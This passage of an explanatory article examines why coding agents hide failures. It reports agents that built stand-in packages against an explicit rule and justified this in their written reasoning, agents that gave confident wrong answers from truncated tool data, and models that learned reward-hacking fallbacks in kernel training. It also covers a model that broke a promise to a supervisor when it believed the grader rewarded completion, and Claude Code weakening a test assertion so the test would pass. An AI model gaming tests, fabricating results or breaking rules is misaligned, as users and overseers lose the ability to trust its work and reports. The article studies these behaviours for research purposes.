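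The rule looks less effective after a follow-up in which Matter showed agents `CONTRIBUTING.md` at the first step. In 12 of these runs the rule was in the prompt, and agents built a stand-in in all 12. Counting the earlier runs, agents broke the rule in 27 of 36. Moving the rule to `CONTRIBUTING.md` didn't help much either. Agents built a stand-in in 21 of 24 runs, though many had never opened the file. When Matter showed them the file at the start, they built a stand-in in 9 of 12.

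SetupX saves a short written thought with each command, so Matter could read what agents wrote just before they broke the rule. In a run on `feedpin`, the agent planned to write a mock, recalled that the rule forbade it, and found that it could not reach the company's package server. Three steps after its first plan, it mentioned the rule again but noted that, according to the documentation, a set-up job normally installs this package. It concluded that supplying the package was part of setting up the environment and not a way around the tests, and it created the mock in the same step.

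An agent working on `sentinelclaim` made the same reversal in a single reply. It restated the rule and concluded that it ought to report a failure. Then it reconsidered, reasoning that it would not be stubbing the tests, only providing something the project required. Both agents understood the rule well enough to repeat it, but broke it by classifying the stub as set-up work. Matter warns that such texts show what an agent wrote before acting, but not necessarily why it acted.

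The agent on `feedpin` also called its surroundings a test environment, and an agent in another run said the repository seemed to exist only for testing. Stubs do little harm in an exercise, so an agent that thinks it is doing one may see little reason to avoid them. In response, Matter made two of the repositories more realistic. Without a rule, Qwen3.5 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna then each built stand-ins in 16 of 16 runs, so suspicion of a test is probably not the main cause.

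### Asking for a report instead of a pass

Agents built stand-ins even when the task didn't require the tests to pass. Matter built a simpler agent and compared two wordings on `sentinelclaim` and `certpin`. One asked the agent to configure the repository so that its tests run and pass. The other asked it to configure the environment and report whether the tests pass, so the agent could have completed the task by truthfully reporting that they didn't. Agents built a stand-in in all 24 runs with either wording. They also set up a third repository, whose requirements they could meet, in all 24 of its runs.

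Zhong and colleagues found something similar with their contradictory tests. When they removed the demand to pass all tests from a loosely worded prompt, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. In both experiments, though, the agents still knew about the tests. Matter's agent received the test command with its task, and Zhong and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts with feedback on the failed tests. Rewording one sentence may change little if the rest of the set-up still encourages the agent to pass the tests.

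Matter's samples are small, with 8 to 24 runs per condition. The experiments with the two-sentence rule used a single model, and every repository presented a version of the same obstacle. Even 24 stand-ins in 24 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 90%. The finding that agents usually build the stand-in is well supported for these repositories, but the smaller differences between prompts are uncertain.

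### Broken tools and confident answers

Kaynar and colleagues asked their agents to find answers, such as a company's total revenue, rather than to pass tests. The agents had eight tools, including a file reader, a database and a web connection. The minimum number of tool calls ranged from two to seven across the 30 tasks. Each task had a known right answer and another way to reach it if one tool failed.

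The test system, RetryRealistic, made a chosen call fail in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were temporary, and each new attempt had a 50% chance of success. The other faults were permanent, and some were genuine, such as a file that the operating system refused to open. Four models each completed 525 runs with a planned fault, or 2,100 in all, though in 118 of these the agent never made the call that would have failed. A separate model then compared each final answer with the correct one.

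| Model | Correct | Confident wrong answer | Honest failure | Wrong answers as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 8% |

The last column follows from the others and is the one that matters to a user who has received an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from faults almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

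Both failure categories are broad. "Honest failure" includes runs in which the agent gave no answer at all. A "confident wrong answer" can be an arithmetic slip unrelated to the fault, and the paper gives no error rate for runs without faults. Two judging models did apply the categories consistently, agreeing on 94% of the runs they both graded. They agreed on only 67% when sorting runs by behaviour, such as retry loops or fabrication.

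### Silent ingestion

The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Correct | Confident wrong answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated but plausible data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

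In one run, a file reader returned only half the rows of a revenue table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The agent added correctly, and every number it used came from the file. The 38.3% figure probably understates the problem, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, it left the data unchanged.

Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts faulty data without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on that data. `order_total` treats the 0 from `get_price` similarly, but unlike that function, a language model could in principle notice that a table ends too early.

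The paper contrasts faults that return partial data with hard denials, which it says lead agents to report that the data are unavailable. The table supports the claim about partial data better than the claim about denials. Permission errors led to wrong answers about as often as timeouts did. The main difference was that agents seldom found a way around a locked file, so they reported failure more often. Fault type explains only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model 3.8%, so most of the variation has other causes.

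For permanent faults, confident wrong answers were less common in runs where the agent retried more. The researchers counted how often agents repeated a call that had visibly failed. With at most one retry, 20.7% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. With three or more, 7.0% did, and 82.2% ended in honest failure. This is evidence against the idea that agents fabricate after many failed attempts, as they run out of steps, but it doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest. A truncated table never fails visibly, so those runs fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent does. Among permission and login errors alone, the rate of wrong answers stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

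When a call returned truncated or malformed data, agents repeated that same call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in a wrong answer. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether checking again helps, and a repeat would have returned faulty data anyway.

The payload test gives better evidence about the cause because it changed only what the tool returned and kept the tool and the moment of failure the same. Each version was run 324 times.

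| What the tool returned | Correct | Confident wrong answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data are unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents gave fewer than half as many wrong answers when they received a denial instead of partial data. They admitted failure about as often, so correct answers rose by almost as much as wrong answers fell, presumably because the denial made agents look for the other route to the data. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, but the smallest model's rate fell only from 37% to 33%.

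Two other experiments support the distinction between visible and invisible faults. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with a tool that never returned a usable value. Under a prompt telling the model to rely on the tool's result, it gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest. That figure includes answers that merely repeat "[REDACTED]" as the value, which are unlikely to mislead anyone.

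Truncation produced only 3.5% dishonest answers in that experiment, compared with 38.3% wrong answers in RetryRealistic, but the term refers to different faults in the two experiments. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, so the model had no value to report. A revenue table that loses half its rows can still be summed, but the total will be wrong.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents noticed faults. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, partly because the test environments produce their own errors. Some of the 58.8% may therefore be false alarms that coincided with a fault.

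### Step-by-step reasoning

When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, but confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. When the data was truncated, confident wrong answers rose from 38% to 52%. Writing out the reasoning evidently led agents to withhold some wrong answers but did not help them find more right ones. An agent that writes down that a table looks incomplete can then act on it.

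Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their plans more often and recovered about equally well. Kraishan's models differed in training, whereas the RetryRealistic experiment removed the written steps from a given model. Kraishan also judged noticing by what an agent said after the faulty result, and a reasoning model might react to a fault without mentioning it. For now, the benefit holds for written reasoning in RetryRealistic, and we can't assume that a model sold as a reasoning model will notice more faults.

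Telling agents to be honest helped in some cases. When Kaynar and colleagues instructed agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, wrong answers after permission errors fell from 15% to 6%, but with truncated data they went from 38% to 40%. The instruction can't help an agent that hasn't noticed that data is missing. Matter's agents, however, did know that the installation had failed, because they wrote about it.

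### Whether the goal explains the difference

In RetryRealistic, 78.1% of permission errors, a form of hard denial, ended in an honest failure. In Matter's runs, nearly all agents without a rule responded to a hard denial by writing a stub. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek V4 was the most honest agent in RetryRealistic but was also among the models that wrote stubs for Matter. Matter does not say how many runs used DeepSeek V4.

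The obvious explanation is the agent's goal. An agent answering a user's question can report that the data are unavailable, but that report won't make a test pass. One of Matter's later results is consistent with this explanation. Agents in Repo2Run built stand-ins in 13 of 16 runs, even with a special tool for reporting problems. Matter then replaced the prompt with one that put less weight on passing tests and left out a reminder to run them after every step, and the number fell to zero. The new prompt was also shorter, so the change in goal may not explain the whole drop. The comparison of the two wordings is evidence against the goal explanation.

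Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, give stronger evidence against this explanation. They asked 11 models questions about an attached file and disabled every tool that could read it. The agents' goal was to answer the questions, and the failure was obvious, but on average they did not report it in 62.5% of cases. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2.

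Many of those questions required a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points, though this comparison also included tasks with a readable but unhelpful file. So whether the agent must produce an answer or a passing test may matter less than whether it can report failure in the result, as it can in free text but not in a multiple-choice answer or a test result. That would explain most of these findings, but not Matter's request for a report, which gave ample opportunity to report failure and still produced 24 stand-ins.

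An agent's response may also depend on how much it can learn about what is missing. Tests show exactly what a missing package has to return, and the agent can run them to confirm that its stub works, whereas a locked file gives no hint of the revenue inside it. However, Guo and colleagues found that agents asked to download a file they could not obtain fabricated it about as often after the researchers removed all hints about its contents.

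The findings conflict partly because the researchers classify agents' behaviour differently. In those download tasks, GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file but labelled it as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues classed as honest. Matter would class a clearly labelled stub as fabrication if the tests passed. Kaynar and colleagues would class an agent that stopped without an answer as honest. A fair comparison would test the same agents with the same package missing, ask some for passing tests and others for a result that only the package can compute, then grade both groups on what they told the user.

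RetryRealistic also grades answers, not code, so its percentages don't measure how often agents write programs that hide a failure. Errors in answers can still carry over into code, because a coding agent reads files and queries databases before it writes anything. Suppose an agent queries the shop's database for all order statuses and receives six of the nine. It may then write a sales report that ignores orders with the other three statuses. Unlike a wrong answer in a chat, which misleads one person once, the report would leave out those orders every day, with no exception or error message.

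## Where the habit comes from: tests, human approval or imitation

Users don't ask coding agents to price lamps at zero or leave three order statuses out of a sales report. If agents write such code, the cause probably lies in how companies train the models, in the code the models learn from, or in how users phrase their requests. Programmers and researchers have proposed four explanations: rewards for passing tests, human raters who dislike crashes, users who accept whatever runs, and imitation of existing code. Most of them have no access to the training runs they describe, so much of this is conjecture.

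### When masking pays

Suppose a model in training writes a program in which one operation might fail. The model earns a reward of 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Three chances determine whether it gains anything from a handler that returns a substitute value:

- *f* is the chance that the operation fails while the tests are running.
- *g* is the chance that the program still passes with the substitute value after such a failure.
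- *h* is the chance that one of the tests requires the program to raise the error.

If the rest of the program is correct, it passes with probability 1 − *f* without the handler. With the handler, it also passes after a share *g* of the failures, but it fails whenever a test requires the error. For small values of *f* and *h*, the handler therefore changes the chance of a reward by about

*f* × *g* − *h*

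With *f* = 0.05, *g* = 0.4 and *h* = 0, the handler raises the pass rate by 0.02, from 9,500 programs out of 10,000 to 9,700. If *h* is 0.03 instead, it lowers the pass rate by about 0.01. Requiring the error in one task out of 50 (*h* = 0.02) would be enough to remove the gain.

| Situation | *f* | *g* | *h* | Pass without handler | Pass with handler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test requires the error | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0 | 95% | 97% |
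| Some tests require the error | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 95% | 94.1% |
| The tests always reject the substitute | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| A weaker model, some tests require the error | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 70% | 79.5% |

In the third row, a test expects `get_price` to return 19.99. Returning 0 neither raises nor lowers the reward there, so the model has no incentive to drop the handler. The last row suggests that masking raises the reward most when the model's code often breaks, as it does early in training and on hard tasks.

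A gain of two percentage points can add up because training repeats the comparison many times. As a crude illustration, suppose each round multiplies the odds that the model writes the handler by 97/95. A model that starts with handlers in 3% of its programs would then reach 50% after about 170 rounds. Real training algorithms work differently, but they also reinforce whatever passes slightly more often.

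Failures can be far more common in the training environment than in production. In a sandbox without internet access, every call to an outside service fails, so *f* is close to 1 for those calls.

Code with a fallback can pass its tests when they don't depend on the fallback's result. Suppose `checkout` calculates the right total, then crashes while emailing the receipt because of a misspelled attribute. A handler around the email lets a test of the total pass. In the Hacker News discussion of Karpathy's post, reproduced by frontpage, a participant offered a broader argument as "pure speculation". Some programs, the participant argued, are "buggy enough to emit exceptions" but still produce the right answer once they swallow them. The handler rarely harms correct programs, on this account, because they seldom raise exceptions during the tests.

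We don't know *h* for any company's training tests, but it may well be low. *TritonRL* (2025) notes that unit tests often miss edge cases. A failed database connection is a typical one.

### A silent fallback learned in training

Researchers have seen a model learn to mask failures in one specialised kind of code. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The model had to replace standard operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, with custom kernels, and the reward depended on correct results and speed. In one example, the model produced code that in simplified form looks like this:

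```python
try:
    return custom_relu(x)
except Exception:
    print("Custom kernel failed, using default")
    return torch.relu(x)
```

The custom kernel was faulty, so the program used PyTorch's own version. Here *g* is close to 1, because the fallback is the operation the custom kernel is supposed to reproduce. If half of the model's kernels failed, the handler would raise the pass rate from 50% to nearly 100%. The results are correct, but anyone who wanted a faster kernel gets PyTorch's version instead, and only a printed line indicates the switch.

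The researchers responded by giving a reward of 0 to any kernel containing `try` or `except`. This rule works for kernels, which can usually do without exception handlers, but the code for a web shop sometimes needs them.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six tricks of this sort. In "Ghost Optimization", the program contains a faster version that never runs, so it always falls back to the standard operation. Another trick runs a custom kernel and ignores its result, and neither of these needs an exception handler.

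These cases are good evidence that a test-based reward can teach a model to use silent fallbacks. They are weaker evidence about general-purpose assistants, because few programming tasks come with a correct answer that the program can call.

### How far masking resembles test gaming

In both masking and test gaming, the program passes the check without doing what the check is meant to verify. The compiler that memorised its test inputs and the kernel that called PyTorch were both credited with work they didn't do.

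One difference is that masking leaves the tests alone. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports how often agents took various shortcuts before the developers blocked them:

| Shortcut | How often | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the project's history, which can contain the solution | 4.6% to 20.5% | Reduce the history to a single entry while the agent works |
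| Editing the test files | 2.4% to 19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to them |
| Downloading the official fix | 1.9% | Block the agent's internet access |

None of these defences would stop an agent from putting `return 0` in an exception handler, because that is an ordinary edit to the program it was asked to write. Blocking internet access might even make such edits more common, since more operations would fail.

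The same source describes a masked failure in the training system. When a repository did not build completely, the agent could receive a reward of 0, the same as for bad work. The developers changed the system to report a failed set-up explicitly, and the right fix for `get_price` is likewise to report the failure.

Masking also doesn't require any intention to deceive. A model can learn to write broad exception handlers because programs with handlers passed tests slightly more often, without representing a test or a grader. Editing a test file requires at least knowing that the file exists. Matter's agents were closer to test gaming, since they had to work out what would pass the tests before they could write a suitable stub.

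Human programmers also write code that hides failures, without being trained by a reward algorithm. According to one participant in the Hacker News discussion, the columnist Verity Stob called this "nailing the corpse in an upright position". A masked failure alone is therefore not evidence that a model was gaming its reward.

### Karpathy's complaint

The best-known version of the test-based explanation is a joke that Karpathy (2025) made in October. He wrote that he did not know what the companies were doing to their models during reinforcement learning, the reward-driven part of training, and invited readers to sign a petition for "improved rewards in cases of exceptions". He included a function that divides one number by another, surrounded by checks and anxiously worded log messages. The function returns infinity if the first number is more than half the largest that Python can store,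 so dividing such a number by itself would give infinity instead of 1.

Several readers pointed out that the function was a parody, and others suspected that the prompt had asked for extreme caution. Either way, the function is weak evidence of how models normally write code. The replies are more useful because developers described what they saw in their own work. One kept running into handlers that failed silently or returned a fallback or mock response, and constantly had to remind Claude to fail fast. Another said that a good 10% of a project's instruction file consisted of telling Claude not to handle exceptions silently. A third had a 40-line function that compared letters with numbers, and GitHub's assistant Copilot kept offering "guard rails" for the future, even though new letters were unlikely to be added.

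Developers disagreed about which models have this habit. One blamed all the recent major models, while another, on Hacker News, said GPT didn't do this and accused Anthropic of trying to sell more tokens. A third welcomed Claude Sonnet 4.5's defensive style after "the bonanza of swallowed exceptions in previous iterations". People who reply to a complaint are likely to share it, and nobody gave a count. The reports suggest that the habit is common enough to annoy experienced programmers, but nobody can tell from the finished code alone which stage of training produced it.

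If test-based rewards are the cause, masking should increase while models are trained on those rewards and decrease when more of the tests require the code to raise an error. The kernel examples fit this explanation. Nogueira and colleagues also found that revisions that stopped a crash produced a wrong answer more often than a right one. That fits too, although their models were responding to test results rather than being trained on them.

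### What models believe about their graders

A model may also learn something more general from tests, namely to write whatever it thinks the grader likes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on OpenAI's o3 and several other models. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. (The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.)

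The study covered error handling and two other coding habits, the choice between single and double quotation marks and the choice between two ways of building a list. In error handling, the defensive style catches specific exceptions and returns a fallback, while the alternative fails fast through an assertion or a raised exception.

The method works as follows:

1. A language model writes thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers defensive code and users prefer code that fails fast. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
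2. The researchers train one copy of the tested model on each set. The documents describe only what graders and users want, not how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to copy.
3. Both copies solve the same programming tasks. The researchers compare how often each writes defensive code.

The grader's and users' preferences need to conflict because a model told only what the grader prefers might infer that users prefer the same thing. If it then wrote more defensive code, it could be responding to either preference.

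The result is a difference in log-odds:

Δ = logit *R*(grader defensive, users fail-fast) − logit *R*(grader fail-fast, users defensive)

*R* is the share of programs with defensive code, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. In a made-up example, the first copy writes defensive code in 60% of programs and the second in 20%. The odds are 1.5 and 0.25, a sixfold difference, so Δ is about 1.8. A positive value means that the model follows the grader.

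The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that focused on o3's capabilities and included no safety training. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader's side rose between the early and late checkpoints in all three contests. Its preference between two other authorities changed comparatively little. The late checkpoints also recalled the documents more often, but the preference for the grader's side still rose when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly.

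The o3 results average across the three coding habits, so they don't isolate error handling. There is more direct evidence on error handling from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of it on coding tasks until it learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, beliefs about the grader changed this version's error handling, quotation marks and list-building much more than the original model's. For list-building, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the trained version.

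In another example, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents claiming that the leadership liked `try` blocks. When they asked for a function that replaces "bad" with "good" in a list of sentences, the model planned a separate handler for each layer of the program and a fallback for anything else.

Højmark and colleagues treat error handling as a matter of taste. That seems more reasonable for the choice of quotation marks than for a fallback that can hide a failure. In a separate experiment, they made completing a task conflict with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the task. The late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs after reading that the grader rewarded completion, and in 9% after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

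The study suggests that if a heavily trained model believes graders prefer code that never crashes, it may mask failures even when users want errors to surface. The researchers supplied the beliefs, so the study doesn't show that real graders have this preference or that models normally believe they do. It also covers only one o3 training run, and the increase was uncertain on the coding exercises that most resembled ordinary agent work.

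One of the paper's control measurements gives some evidence against the test-based explanation. Before adding any documents, the researchers measured how often each o3 checkpoint used `try` blocks on short Python tasks. The rates were "similarly close to the edge", meaning near 0 or 100%, at every checkpoint, so this part of the training didn't greatly change how often o3 used them on these tasks. The habit could have developed before the first checkpoint or appear only in longer programs, where more can go wrong.

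Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports published with new models. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. Claude Fable 5 distinguished more strongly between training environments that were easier and harder to exploit as training went on. These observations suggest that some models keep track of their graders, but neither concerns error handling.

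### Raters who see the crash

Parris calls the second explanation the *Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis*. People who compare programs will probably give a low score to one that crashes. They may give a higher score to one that returns a wrong or incomplete result, particularly if they run it once in a simple sandbox. Over many comparisons, the model learns to avoid visible failures.

The formula for tests also applies to human approval, with *g* as the chance that the substitute satisfies the rater and *h* as the chance that the rater notices the handler and objects to it. The invented sales in `best_sellers` would fail a test that compares exact figures, but a rater who doesn't know how many lamps the shop sold has no reason to doubt 412. Human approval can therefore explain invented data more easily than tests with exact answers can. Tests may better explain an exception swallowed in code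 they don't check.

Parris developed the hypothesis after coding agents repeatedly put silent handlers into software meant to keep audit records. The scanner later found a gap between agents' and people's files. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but tests or imitation would produce the same gap. According to Parris, earlier safety research discussed the tendency mainly in evasive chatbot answers, and Parris
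extended the idea to code.

An experiment could have people rate pairs of programs that differ only in how they report a failure. If raters preferred the silent version, that would support the first half of the hypothesis, that human raters reward code that hides failures. Testing whether those ratings teach models the habit would require training a model on them. Experienced programmers who read the code might well prefer the version that raises an exception, so the result could depend on whom a company hires as raters and how much time it gives them.

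*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compares models before and after a different kind of training, instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. On SAFIM, a benchmark for filling gaps in existing code, 10% of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's failures involved extra or redundant code before the tuning and 58% did afterwards. Later training can evidently make a model add things nobody requested. However, the additions included explanatory text mixed into the code, so we can't assume many were exception handlers.

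### Users who accept the code

Twiss proposed a similar explanation after the missing-column test, but with users in place of paid raters. When someone accepts an assistant's suggestion, the company may treat that as a success and train the next model accordingly. The user usually decides within minutes, but a false price may not be noticed until the end of the month, after the company has already counted the suggestion as a success.

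This gives a more specific prediction than the hypothesis about raters. Masking should become more common in assistants trained on users' decisions, especially those with many users who can't read the code. Models trained without such data should be less affected. Testing this would require companies to reveal what they train on. The only evidence Twiss offers is the missing-column test.

User feedback could also discourage the habit. Developers who keep telling Claude to stop swallowing exceptions give Anthropic a clear signal, if the company uses their corrections. The result would depend on whether experienced users who object outnumber inexperienced ones who are glad that the program runs.

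### Tutorials, beginners and requests for robust code

Models may also write broad exception handlers because people do. One participant in the Hacker News discussion blamed "expert beginners", who write a lot of code and try to guard against everything that could happen. Another suspected material for job interviews, where candidates earn credit for handling cases that rarely occur, and a third mentioned tutorials. Parris's scanner found many swallowed exceptions in human-written files too, so models have many examples to learn from.

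If models only imitated, their code would contain roughly as many exception handlers as the code they learned from. The small models that Li and colleagues tested fit this pattern. But imitation doesn't easily explain why agents in Parris's study suppressed exceptions more often than people did. Perhaps the training data contain more tutorials than production code, or later training strengthens a habit that began as imitation. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already sometimes writes, so the first handlers may well come from imitation.

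Differences between models also suggest that a shared supply of public code isn't the whole explanation. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) gave the same 150 requests for construction-safety scripts to three models:

| Model | Scripts with error handling | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 5 | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35 | 23.3% |

All three models received identical requests, so the requests can't explain the gap between them. The models presumably learned from much of the same public code, although their makers may have selected it differently. The study counted any error handling, good or bad, and tested fairly old models.

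The gap also doesn't show that more reinforcement learning produces more handlers. Højmark and colleagues found that both the original Kimi K2.5 and Redwood Research's version trained to exploit tests almost never wrote `try` blocks in the task with the promise.

Users can prompt the habit by asking for code that is "robust" or "handles all edge cases". A person might respond by checking the input and raising clear errors, but a model can satisfy the request more easily by catching every exception. Li and colleagues' robustness prompt explicitly discouraged exceptions. Such wording is probably not the main cause, though, because developers report masked failures even when they tell the model to fail fast, and Matter's agents still built stand-ins when asked only to report whether the tests passed.

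Companies also write instructions against the habit. In its prompting guide for Codex, OpenAI bans broad exception handlers and tells the model not to return early on invalid input without reporting it. OpenAI's *gpt 5.3 codex*, a guide to a later model, repeats the ban. This suggests OpenAI still considered the instruction useful, but the guides don't explain why the model needs it.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

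The explanations could all be true, so an experiment should estimate how much each one contributes. Researchers would train copies of one model in different ways and give them the same programming tasks. They would run the resulting programs, switch off the database or another service, and record whether the code reported the failure to its caller. Counting `try` blocks would not be enough, because a handler that raises a clearer error is an improvement.

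| Explanation | What the researchers would change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Add tests that require errors until *h* exceeds *f* × *g* | Less masking than after training with ordinary tests |
| Raters | Show raters what each program does when a service is down | Less masking than after training with ordinary ratings |
| Users | Count accepted code as a success only after a month without repairs | Less masking than when acceptance counts immediately |
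| Existing code | Test the model before any reward-based training | Masking is already about as common as in the finished model |
| Wording of requests | Ask for the same program with and without the word "robust" | More masking when the request contains the word |

The researchers would need about 1,100 programs from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in masking from 20% to 25% of programs at the usual 5% significance level.

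A cheaper study could use open models whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. Researchers could measure masking after training on existing code, after training on human ratings, and after training on tests. An increase at one stage would narrow down the cause, but each stage also changes the model in other ways. Comparing training on ordinary tests with training on tests that require errors is more precise because everything else can stay the same. It would also be fairly easy for a company that already trains models on tests, since it would only have to add some that switch off a service and expect an exception.

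## How masked failures pass tests and review

Few projects have tests that switch off a service and expect an exception, so code that hides a failure usually meets only the ordinary checks between a coding agent and live users. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to let customers add a delivery note to an order. The request doesn't mention that the database column for notes holds at most 200 characters, and the agent writes a function that, like an earlier example, reports "ok" even when the save fails:

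```python
def save_order(db, order):
    try:
        db.insert("orders", order)
    except Exception:
        logger.warning("Insert failed")
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

If a customer writes a longer note, the database rejects the order, but the customer still receives a confirmation.

Five checks could stop this function before customers use it: the agent's own trial run, unit tests, static analysis, review by a language model and review by a person. These checks don't miss faults independently of each other. If they did, and each missed 30% of faults, only about one fault in 400 would pass all five. But the trial run and the tests both depend on some sign of failure, which the handler removes. Reviewers read the code and don't need such a sign, but they may read less closely when the tests have passed.

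### The agent's own run

An agent usually tries out its code before it finishes. Here it might save a sample order with the note "Leave with a neighbour", which fits into the column. Even if it tried a 300-character note, which is too long, the program would still print "ok" and end with exit status 0, which signals success to the operating system. The log line would be the only clue, and the agent would see it only if the log appears in the terminal. The harness may also miss the failure. In Matter's experiments, two harnesses recorded stubs as successful set-ups.

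The strictness of the surrounding software also affects what an agent can learn from a trial run. In *MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026), models wrote programs that trade Bitcoin according to a trader's instructions. The engine running them raises an error if a program stores text or `None` between steps. When the researchers removed this rule and reran the programs that had failed only because of it, the share of programs that ran to the end rose from 60.1% to 70.6% for the larger of two open Qwen models. For the smaller one, in an easier version of the task, it rose from 48.8% to 71.3%.

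The lenient engine turned most of the additional programs' crashes into wrong trades. Without these programs, the larger model's programs took the intended position in 17.2% of time steps on average, counting only steps in which the program or a correct version held a position. Including them lowered the average to 16.9%, so the additional programs must have averaged only about 15%. An agent can use an error message to correct its program, but it has no reason to look for a fault when the run completes.

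### Unit tests and mocks

A unit test for `save_order` would probably use a mock in place of the database:

```python
def test_save_order():
    db = Mock()
    result = save_order(db, {"item": "Lamp", "note": "Ring twice"})
    assert result == {"status": "ok"}
```

`Mock` is Python's ready-made stand-in, and by default it accepts any call. It has no 200-character limit and never loses its connection. The test would pass even if the function called `db.isnert`, or if somebody deleted the line that saves the order. A mock assertion, which checks how the program used the mock, would catch both mistakes:

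```python
db.insert.assert_called_once_with("orders", order)
```

A test that mocks `db.insert` will not catch an exception swallowed by `save_order` if the mock never raises one. To catch it, a test has to make `db.insert` fail and expect `save_order` to report the failure. An agent that treats its handler as correct might write a test with a failing database and still expect "ok". Tests in agents' pull requests seldom reach the error handling.

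Programmers tend to mock the components most likely to cause trouble in production. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Spadini and others in which 83% of tests with mocks replaced something hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. It also cites Hora and others, who examined over 1.2 million commits and found that agents add mocks more often than people do.

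To see how good such tests are, Ning and colleagues took 165 sets of tests for real Java and Python projects, removed the mocks, their canned answers and the mock assertions, and had models and agents write replacements. They then planted faults in the code under test, such as a missing call, a repeated call or a changed argument. They kept only faults that the reference tests caught through mock assertions and that checks on the program's output missed. One such fault would be a version of `save_order` that returns "ok" without calling the database.

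All three agents used the same model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, which the researchers also tested alone:

| Who wrote the missing parts | Java tests that passed | Java faults caught | Python tests that passed | Python faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 44.1% | 68.9% | 86.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Code | 71.2% | 70.7% | 79.2% | 89.8% |
| OpenCode | 83.1% | 60.0% | 82.8% | 81.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 88.7% | 64.2% | 96.0% | 69.9% |

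The agents got many more Java tests to pass because they could run the tests and repair them. In Python, the agents' tests missed 10% to 30% of the faults, while tests written by the model alone missed 2.5%. The researchers conclude that repeated repair often makes tests less strict. The Python results support this better than the Java results, where the score for the model alone varied by about 10 percentage points between runs. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the fault scores cover only tests that passed, and the agents' passing Java tests presumably include harder ones.

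In the Zipkin project, Claude Code weakened a test while repairing it. The reference test required exactly two calls to a method, but Claude Code's assertion expected one, and its test failed. The agent then changed the assertion to "at least once" instead of correcting the number. The test passed, but it would also pass with ten calls. In a function that charges a customer's card, an assertion like this would not detect a second charge.

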